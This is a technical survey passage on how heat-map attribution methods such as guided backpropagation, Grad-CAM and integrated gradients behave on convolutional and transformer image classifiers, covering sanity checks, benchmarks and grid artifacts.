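Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, then tested which parts of the architecture mattered. They trained every network the same way and added three features of transformers, but not attention, to a ResNet: cutting the image into large separate patches at the start, larger kernels, and fewer normalization and activation layers. The table shows accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet, except for the third column, which shows an error score.

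| Network | Stylized-ImageNet | Corrupted images (error, lower is better) | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Modified ResNet | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% | 33.0% |

In one version of the ResNet, cutting the image into 16-pixel patches alone raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.2 points. Larger kernels generally helped too, but the gains levelled off as the width approached 13. A purely convolutional network of similar size can match or exceed DeiT-S on all four tests, so the earlier conclusion that self-attention is the key to this robustness was too strong.

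## Does a heat map show what the network learned or how it is built?

A heat map usually shows both what the network learned and how it is built, and the mix depends on the attribution method. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient, produces a recognizable picture of the object even from a network with random weights. Grad-CAM depends on the learned weights, but it also relies on each cell of a coarse map describing the pixels beneath it, which is only roughly true in a deep network.

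### How three common methods work

To compute the input gradient, backpropagation starts with the value 1 at a class's logit and works back through the layers. At a convolution, it multiplies each output's value by the kernel's weights and adds up the results at each input. At a ReLU, it passes a value on if the ReLU's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, because a ReLU that outputs zero still outputs zero after a tiny change in its input. The values that reach the pixels are the derivatives of the logit with respect to those pixels, and they usually look like noise when displayed as an image.

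Guided backpropagation follows the same steps but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. An older method, DeconvNet, applies only this extra rule and ignores the sign of the ReLU's input.

| Input to the ReLU | Value arriving from above | Input gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
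| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra rule gives much cleaner pictures, but the result is no longer the derivative of the logit.

Grad-CAM computes its map at the last convolutional layer. Suppose that layer has two cells and two channels. The first channel has the values 4 and 0 and a gradient of 0.5 at both cells, and the second has the values 1 and 3 and a gradient of −1 at both. Each channel's weight is its average gradient, so the weights are 0.5 and −1, and the weighted sums at the two cells are 2 − 1 = 1 and 0 − 3 = −3. The ReLU changes the −3 to 0, and software stretches the resulting map, (1, 0), over the image.

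Two other methods multiply gradients by the input. Gradient × input does this directly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank baseline to the real image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the real image and the baseline.

### Comparing trained and random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They did the same with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

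The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation barely changed, even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random. The outline survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. For a digit on a background of zeros, any gradient gives a map in the shape of the digit.

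In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what a digit looks like, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues trace part of this to convolution. They analysed a network with one random kernel, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the kernel weights that touch it, counting only positions where the ReLU is active. For example, if the kernel is (2, −1) and the input row is 1 1 1 1 5 5 5 5, the ReLU is active everywhere except where the kernel straddles the step, since 2×1 − 5 is negative. Leaving out the two end pixels, the gradient is 1 1 −1 2 1 1. It is constant in the flat areas and changes only at the edge, although the kernel was not trained to find edges. Adebayo and colleagues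 suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but did not prove it.

An edge detector uses no network, but its output resembles some attribution maps. Viewers can easily mistake this output for an explanation, because the edges in a photograph often belong to the object in the network's prediction.

### How guided backpropagation rebuilds the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why guided backpropagation works so well on random networks in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Their simplest case has one convolutional layer with random filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer of random weights.

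For any patch of the image, about half of the random filters respond positively. These filters all partly match the patch, so averaging many of them cancels their other differences and leaves the patch's pattern. The input gradient multiplies each filter by a random weight from the layer above before adding them up. Half of these weights are negative, so the patterns cancel too and the result is noise. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero, so the patterns add up. Doing this for every patch approximately recovers the whole image.

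Locality matters because the number of filters needed to rebuild the image to a given accuracy grows with the number of entries in each filter. A 7 × 7 filter on a colour image has 147 entries, while a fully connected unit on a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognizable cat, and a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with the image shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network's picture was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The argument does not depend on weight sharing, so a locally connected network should also rebuild the image.

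Training changes the map but does not make it specific to a class. Trained filters respond to some patches and not to others, so parts of the image, often the background, disappear from the map. But when Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16, the map stayed almost the same whichever logit they started from. It also stayed almost the same when tiny changes to a panda photograph made the network call it a busby, a tall fur hat, although the input gradient changed greatly. Randomizing only the fully connected layers, which turn features into a class, hardly changed the map either.

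### Objections to the randomization test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check can depend on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both show the digit. In that case, the similarity between the maps is not evidence for or against the method.

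They designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random network should differ. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of objects, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and the label was always the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation marked only the relevant object for a ResNet-18 trained on these pairs, but marked both objects for a random network. On this test, guided backpropagation did as well as the input gradient.

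This shows that guided backpropagation responds to training, as the analysis by Nie and colleagues also implies, since training determines which patches the filters let through. It does not show that the method responds to the class, because every label came from the first group, and a map that ignored the choice of logit would have looked right too.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods, for three reasons:

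- Noise scores best. One common measure, structural similarity, is low when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned pure noise would look ideal. Input gradients are noisy, which helps them pass.
- Randomization leaves part of the network intact. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry values around a randomized layer. The logits after randomizing one layer still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful map should not change much.
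- Strong activations in the layers below tend to dominate even when the weights above are random. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomized unit above.

The results of Adebayo and colleagues also depend heavily on the measure used. For Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps scored in the same high range on structural similarity as guided backpropagation's maps, although Grad-CAM's maps changed by other measures.

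Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than the input gradient, the opposite of its result under randomization. It could still be ignoring the class, because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that marks this object whatever the class would also do well.

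Neither group of critics rejects the idea that an explanation should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization changes a map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomization, which again suggests that altered backward rules cause the failures.

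*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. One averages over several samples to reduce noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applied the original test to a transformer designed to give patch-level explanations. It found that the maps changed strongly, but by the argument above, this alone does not show that they are accurate.

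### What does one Grad-CAM cell describe?

In ResNet-50, global average pooling makes the gradient of a logit the same at all 49 cells of the last feature map. Before Grad-CAM applies its final ReLU, its value for each cell is therefore exactly that cell's contribution to the logit, apart from a constant factor and the bias. Stretching the map over the image assigns that contribution to a square 32 pixels wide, although the cell's theoretical receptive field is 427 pixels wide.

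The assumption is less bad than these widths suggest because the effective field is bell-shaped. If the field follows the bell that Kim and colleagues measured, with a standard deviation of 65 pixels, the cell's own square accounts for only about 4% of the influence, and a square five cells wide for about 61%. Stretching also shifts the map slightly. The top-left unit's field is centred on the top-left pixel of the image, but stretching puts its value in the middle of a 32-pixel square, about 16 pixels further down and to the right.

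The heat map therefore shows the rough location of a large object fairly well, because each cell depends most on pixels near the centre of its receptive field. It is unreliable for details much smaller than the bell-shaped area of influence, such as whether the network used a bird's beak or its eye. It can also fail badly in a photograph where a cell relies on distant context, which the averaged bell does not show. BagNets avoid this problem because each cell has a small theoretical receptive field.

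The same assumption underlies prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. To show where a match occurred, ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity map and draws a box around the highest 10% of values. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the match depends only on the pixels inside the box. They kept those pixels fixed and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would weaken the match, using 40 small steps guided by the gradient. If the box contained everything that mattered, no such change could weaken the match.

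They measured how far the box moved, how much the similarity fell and how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one. On photographs of 200 bird species, changes outside the box affected all four prototype networks they tested. In one example, the similarity fell by 75%. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on most measures, and TesNet, which compares features with prototypes differently, was the least.

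Replacing the ResNet in ProtoPNet and TesNet with VGG-16 improved the results, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. The sizes are consistent with this explanation, since their ResNet-34 has a theoretical receptive field of 899 pixels at its last layer, compared with 196 for VGG-16. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the receptive field.

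A search for the most damaging change shows what a match can depend on, which is more than it usually depends on in unaltered photographs. Still, a doctor or birdwatcher who trusts the box would be wrong about which pixels can change the answer. Training can reduce the problem. Sacha and colleagues passed each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalized differences between the two similarity maps. Together with randomly masked training images, this made the explanations more stable in all four networks, but training took about 40% longer.

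### Networks where the correct attribution is zero

The correct heat map is usually unknown, so researchers cannot tell whether a strange map reflects a strange network or a faulty method. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, partly solved this problem by making some parts of the input unable to affect a given output. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of VGG11 or ResNet-18, and gave each its own classifier, which received nothing from the other three. When a method explains one classifier's output, any attribution to the other photographs is therefore wrong, whatever the network has learned. To make the test harder, they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners.

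The table lists these results beside those of Adebayo and colleagues. It covers the input gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and occlusion at the pixels, and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Map after the weights become random | Attribution to disconnected photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | None |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | None |
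| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes | None |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Marks the other photograph of the same class |
| Occlusion | Not tested | None |

Guided backpropagation passes the disconnection test because no gradient can flow where there is no connection. Passing is therefore a minimum requirement. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot show whether a method marks the right pixels within the connected photograph.

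Grad-CAM can highlight cells the classifier ignores because it averages each channel's gradient over all positions. Suppose a channel has only two cells, both with the value 4, and the classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and ignores the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, gives them 4 and 0.

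This error can occur in networks such as VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, but not in an ordinary ResNet, where the gradient is the same at every position. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet with the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature map to the classifier fixed at zero. Given the receptive fields of the remaining rows, this hid the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked version.

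They then tested it on 100 composite photographs and 100 generated images, each with one animal in the hidden strip and another of the same class above it. They scored each map by dividing its magnitude (the square root of the sum of squares) in the hidden strip by its magnitude over the whole image. A uniform map would score 49%, and a correct one 0%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated images. Eigen-CAM, which does not use gradients or the class, scored 51.7% and 55.8%. HiResCAM was the only one of eight methods to score zero.

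HiResCAM still made a different mistake, which comes from stretching the map over the image. It left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the network's answer. The lowest row of cells that the classifier could use sits over pixel rows 65 to 80, but its receptive field reaches down to row 170. HiResCAM correctly found which cells mattered, but the stretched map hid 82 pixel rows that could affect the answer.

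Rao and colleagues also ran a less artificial version of their test. The four photographs share the convolutional layers, so a cell's receptive field can cross into neighbouring photographs, but each classifier averages only the cells above its own photograph. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended study, reports that the results for networks with small receptive fields were nearly the same as with full disconnection. In the networks tested, most of the influence on a cell evidently came from its own side of the border, as expected from a bell-shaped field when the photographs are 224 pixels wide.

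### How the starting layer and normalization affect the map

Grad-CAM often produces tidier maps than methods that trace the output back to the pixels, but it usually explains only the classifier after the last convolution. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient × input at the last convolutional layer, both located the right photograph in a connected grid about as well as Grad-CAM. All the gradient-based methods did poorly in this test when applied at the pixels.

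Blurring the pixel-level maps closed much of the gap. On VGG11, integrated gradients blurred with a kernel 257 pixels wide did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Rao and colleagues suggest this works because a limited effective receptive field keeps the contributions to a cell close together, so a wide enough blur adds them up.

For gradient × input, the same blur helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18, probably because ResNet-18 has batch normalization and VGG11 doesn't. Batch normalization centres the next layer's inputs on zero, which scrambles whether each one counts for or against the class. When Rao and colleagues tested a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring no longer helped.

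### High scores from the wrong computation

Some newer methods search directly for the pixels that most raise the network's confidence, without using backward rules. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that such a search can find pixels that raise confidence for the wrong reason. Their method optimizes a series of nested masks, each revealing more of the image, to maximize the insertion score. It achieved the best score on every network tested, but its maps were fragmented and noisy, and the search could make a network predict the target class even from a black image.

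Zhang and McMillan tested whether the masks used the network's normal computation. They first found the channels behind its answer to the complete image by switching off channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the class probability most, until that probability fell below half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimized maps kept about 79% to 82% of their score, so most of the score did not depend on the channels that had supported the original answer.

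Jiang and colleagues compared architectures using maps that came from a search for effective masks. Some of the differences they found could therefore reflect how each network responds to partly hidden images, which may not match how it classifies complete ones.

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step of the search that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the complete image. This made the maps more stable and restored their dependence on the original channels, and insertion scores stayed high. It worked on convolutional networks and on a small transformer.

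## Do attribution methods tested on convolutional networks work on other architectures?

Most attribution methods rank in roughly the same order on transformers as on convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and its relatives are the main exception, because they build their heat maps from a late layer, and what that layer contains differs between architectures.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In the broadest comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on eight ImageNet classifiers. Only ResNet-50 is purely convolutional. ViT-B/16 uses attention between all patches, and Swin-B restricts attention to windows. In PVT-v2, each patch attends to a downsampled copy of the feature map, and MaxViT-S uses attention within local blocks and across a sparse grid over the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention,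 and EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation.

Every method explained the predicted class for the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, which adds exact object outlines to ImageNet. Two methods that trace attention weights through the layers worked only on ViT-B/16, so 11 methods ran on all eight networks. The scores covered location, stability, faithfulness to the network's output, concentration and computing time.

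The main test of location is the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest pixel falls inside the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around the object. The dense-mask version measures the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. VarGrad, in the table, scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing game | Grad-CAM++, pointing game | VarGrad, pointing game | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | VarGrad, share inside outline |
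|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
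| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the attribution methods on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. They conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not transfer reliably.

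Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ cause much of the low correlation between architectures. When they are left out and the correlations are recalculated from the published pointing game scores, the mean rises to 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87.

### How far to trust the scores

The pointing game is too easy. The bounding box covers 59% of the image on average, so almost any compact map near the centre scores highly, and eight of the 11 methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50. Scores do not saturate in the dense-mask version. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B falls from 1.00 to 0.51, no method exceeds 0.60 on any network, and VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. However, the dense-mask version is biased against coarse maps, which spill over the edge of an object even when they are centred correctly.

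Neither version tests whether the network used the object. If a classifier recognizes boats by the water, a correct map should highlight the water rather than the boat. For EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM is probably at fault, since VarGrad, SmoothGrad and occlusion all peaked on the object in about 90% of images.

The main faithfulness measure was no better than noise. For each image, it changes 224 pixels (0.4% of the image) 20 times and correlates the change in the network's output with the attribution map's total over those pixels. The average correlation for every method and network lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly ($p = 0.57$). Nishankar and colleagues limit this conclusion to the settings they used. Changing so few pixels may hardly affect the output, so changing larger areas might reveal differences between the methods.

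They also used a single random seed, and because the networks range from about 9 to 88 million weights, the design cannot separate the effects of architecture and size. Some scores may come from far fewer than 1,000 images. All 33 pointing game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. The faithfulness averages also vary about four times as much as chance would produce with 1,000 images, and about as much as it would with 50. The fall from 0.98 to 0.55 is too large to be chance, even with 50 images, but differences of a few hundredths mean little.

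### Why Grad-CAM breaks on some transformers

Grad-CAM needs a feature map in which each value has a position. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual workaround for ViT-B/16, which drops the class token (an extra vector that collects information for the classifier) and arranges the other 196 vectors in a 14 × 14 grid.

EfficientViT has an ordinary 7 × 7 final map, so a missing grid does not explain why Grad-CAM's peak is in the wrong place. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 images to measure how unevenly activity was spread within that map, and found a standard deviation of 0.29 of the mean, compared with 0.56 for Swin-B. They argue that linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every cell, which flattens the map and misplaces the peak. The link between flatness and the misplaced peak is conjecture. Global mixing cannot be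 the whole cause, because ViT-B/16 also mixes all positions and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model.

Grad-CAM++ has a different problem. Instead of averaging a channel's gradient over all positions, it first weights each position by

$$\alpha = \frac{D_2}{2D_2 + S D_3},$$

where $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the channel's value at that position, and $S$ is the sum of the channel's values over all positions. If $D_2 = 1$ and $SD_3 = -1.9$, the weight is 10. If $SD_3$ changes slightly to −1.99, the weight jumps to 100.

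Tests confirmed the instability by measuring the largest relative change in a map across three slightly altered copies of an image. On ViT-B/16, this change averaged 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin-B it averaged 0.2 for both. In a rerun on 100 images, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0 on ViT-B/16 but a maximum of 523, so a few images dominate the average. On MaxViT-S, it produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

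The proposed cause is less certain. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that global attention adds more terms of opposite sign to the denominator than windowed attention does, pushing it towards zero. They did not measure the denominator, and their formula does not support this claim, since $S$ sums over all positions whatever kind of attention the network uses. Small denominators could still be the cause, but it is unclear why they would appear mainly under global attention.

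VarGrad also had an outlier, with an instability of 73.5 on Swin-B compared with 0.9 on PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues remark that a few images with extreme gradients dominate the average. This explanation is more convincing than their hypothesis that noise pushes patches across the borders of Swin's attention windows, because noise changes pixel values but leaves every patch in the same window.

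### Why plain gradients also suffer

The input gradient's pointing game score fell from 0.82 on ResNet-50 to 0.65 on ViT-B/16. *DAVE* (2026) traces such noise to the way a transformer processes its input. In simplified form, a network multiplies its input by a factor that itself depends on the input, $f(x) = w(x)\,x$. The derivative then has two parts:

$$f'(x) = w(x) + w'(x)\,x$$

The first part describes what the network does to this input, and the second describes how that would change if the input changed. In a network built from convolutions and ReLUs, a tiny change to the input almost never switches a ReLU on or off, so the second part is zero. In a transformer, the attention weights change with the input, so the second part is generally not zero. The method keeps only the first part and averages it over altered copies of the image.

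*LibraGrad* (2024) attributes poor attribution maps to unbalanced gradient flow rather than attention, and its correction also improved the maps of MLP-Mixer, a network without attention. Layer normalization was the most important factor. Doubling all the inputs to a layer normalization leaves its output unchanged, so the products of input and gradient at that layer add up to zero, and methods that rely on those products fail to account for the inputs' contributions. After the correction, a general-purpose method outperformed several methods designed for transformers on most measures and models.

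### Grids in the maps

Some patterns in a heat map come from the way a network divides up the image. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps for Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S contained square blocks whose edges matched the cells of the 7 × 7 final map. Swin's shifted windows cannot be the cause, since the other two networks don't have them. Gradient maps for Swin also seemed to have a finer texture aligned with its windows, but this was judged only by eye.

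Patch grids also appear in training-data attribution, which traces a prediction to the training images that influenced it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) scored each training image by whether learning from it would change the network's weights in the same direction as learning from the test image. The gradient of that score with respect to the training image's pixels shows which parts of the image mattered. The resulting maps consistently showed the 16-pixel patches with ViT-B/16, but had no such grid with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

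No weight in the first layer spans two patches, so the gradient passes through each patch separately, as Bacha and George write. They say this limits the map's resolution to the size of a patch, but that doesn't follow, because the layer has separate weights for each pixel within a patch and the gradient can vary from pixel to pixel.

Strided convolutions can produce grids too, such as the checkerboard in the effective receptive fields of ResNets. In an example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 × 2 kernel with three weights of 1 and one of −1 has stride 2, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the other, whatever the image shows. A transformer's patch layer is a convolution with a stride as wide as its kernel, so with 16-pixel patches it can produce a pattern that repeats every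 16 pixels.

Grid artifacts may be most misleading in plain areas such as sky. According to *ElasticDino* (2026), transformer feature maps vary in regions of nearly constant colour even when the content doesn't, and this variation lines up across channels. Grad-CAM adds channels together, so the aligned artifacts probably survive the sum. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) reduces the problem for pixel-level predictions by running the same model with the patch grid in several positions, realigning the outputs and averaging them.

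### A benchmark that found little difference

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They found no support for the idea that attribution methods behave fundamentally differently on transformers. Their benchmark, LATEC, applied 17 methods and 20 metrics to photographs, 3D scans and 3D shapes. For most methods, the ranks differed about as much between two convolutional networks as between a convolutional network and a transformer.

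They named two exceptions, the CAM methods and LRP, which passes a class score back through the layers by fixed rules. The table gives ranks on images, out of 14 methods for the convolutional networks and 17 for the transformer, which was also tested with three attention-based methods. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines.

| Method | Faithfulness, convolutional | Faithfulness, transformer | Stability, convolutional | Stability, transformer |
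|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 9.5 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4 | 14 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| LRP | 11.5 | 16.5 | 2 | 14 |

The two benchmarks therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Among the 14 shared methods, the stability ranks from Klein and colleagues correlate at only 0.35 between the two kinds of network. Without the three CAM methods and LRP, the correlation rises to 0.90.

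The remaining disagreement comes partly from what each group tested. The correlation of 0.35 that Nishankar and colleagues reported is for location alone, which Klein and colleagues left out because it requires annotated images. Klein and colleagues' image tests also included only one transformer, DeiT, which uses ordinary global attention, so they could not have found the failure on linear attention. They scored only 50 images for each combination of method, metric, network and dataset, but they took medians over many metrics, which limits the effect of any one faulty metric.

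### Design choices that change the quality of a map

An attribution method can keep its rank among other methods on another architecture while becoming less accurate. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, measured accuracy with a score that can be compared between networks. They divided each image into 16 squares, blanked one at a time and recorded how far the class's logit fell. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each square.

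Hesse and colleagues first trained each network further, blanking one random square in half the images so that blank squares would be familiar to it. This made the results depend less on what filled the square. Their ranking of methods correlated at 0.99 with the ranking they got using random squares and at 0.96 with the one using blurred squares. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that without such training, the ranking of more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 depended strongly on the fill, as did the ranking on a transformer.

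On ResNet-50, the best general method was a version of integrated gradients, which scored only 0.26. Grad-CAM scored 0.24. BagNet-33's built-in map scored 0.80. Its score is probably below 1 because a blank square also adds evidence, which the map of the original image cannot include.

Most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on ViT-B/16, but the methods' ranking changed little. Scores also fell as ResNets became deeper or wider. Removing batch normalization raised scores for every method tested, and removing the bias terms as well raised them further for almost all. More accurate networks generally had less accurate attribution maps. After extra training, BagNet-33 classified 68.4% of images correctly, ResNet-50 76.9% and ViT-B/16 82.7%.

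Scores also depend on how a finished map is processed. Ignoring the sign of each value cut the score of integrated gradients from 0.20 to 0.11. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of every map before scoring, which may have disadvantaged methods that produce signed values.

### What to check before comparing architectures by heat map

The first check is whether the attribution method tracks each network's output equally well. To test this directly, one can train both networks to tolerate blanked squares, then blank squares of the image and measure how much each output changes. If the method's map agrees with the measured effects in one network but not in the other, a difference between the two networks' maps may only reflect the method's errors.

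Checking a map against a second method of a different kind takes little extra work and can catch errors. On EfficientViT-B2, comparing Grad-CAM with VarGrad would have revealed the misplaced peaks. The layer and the software also need checking, because the instability of plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in one implementation and 0.27 in another. To find grid artifacts, one can shift the image by half a patch, recompute the map and shift it back. Any pattern that moves relative to the object comes from the grid.

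The comparison also needs a baseline from one architecture trained several times from different random initializations. A difference between two architectures is informative only if it is clearly larger than the differences between those runs.
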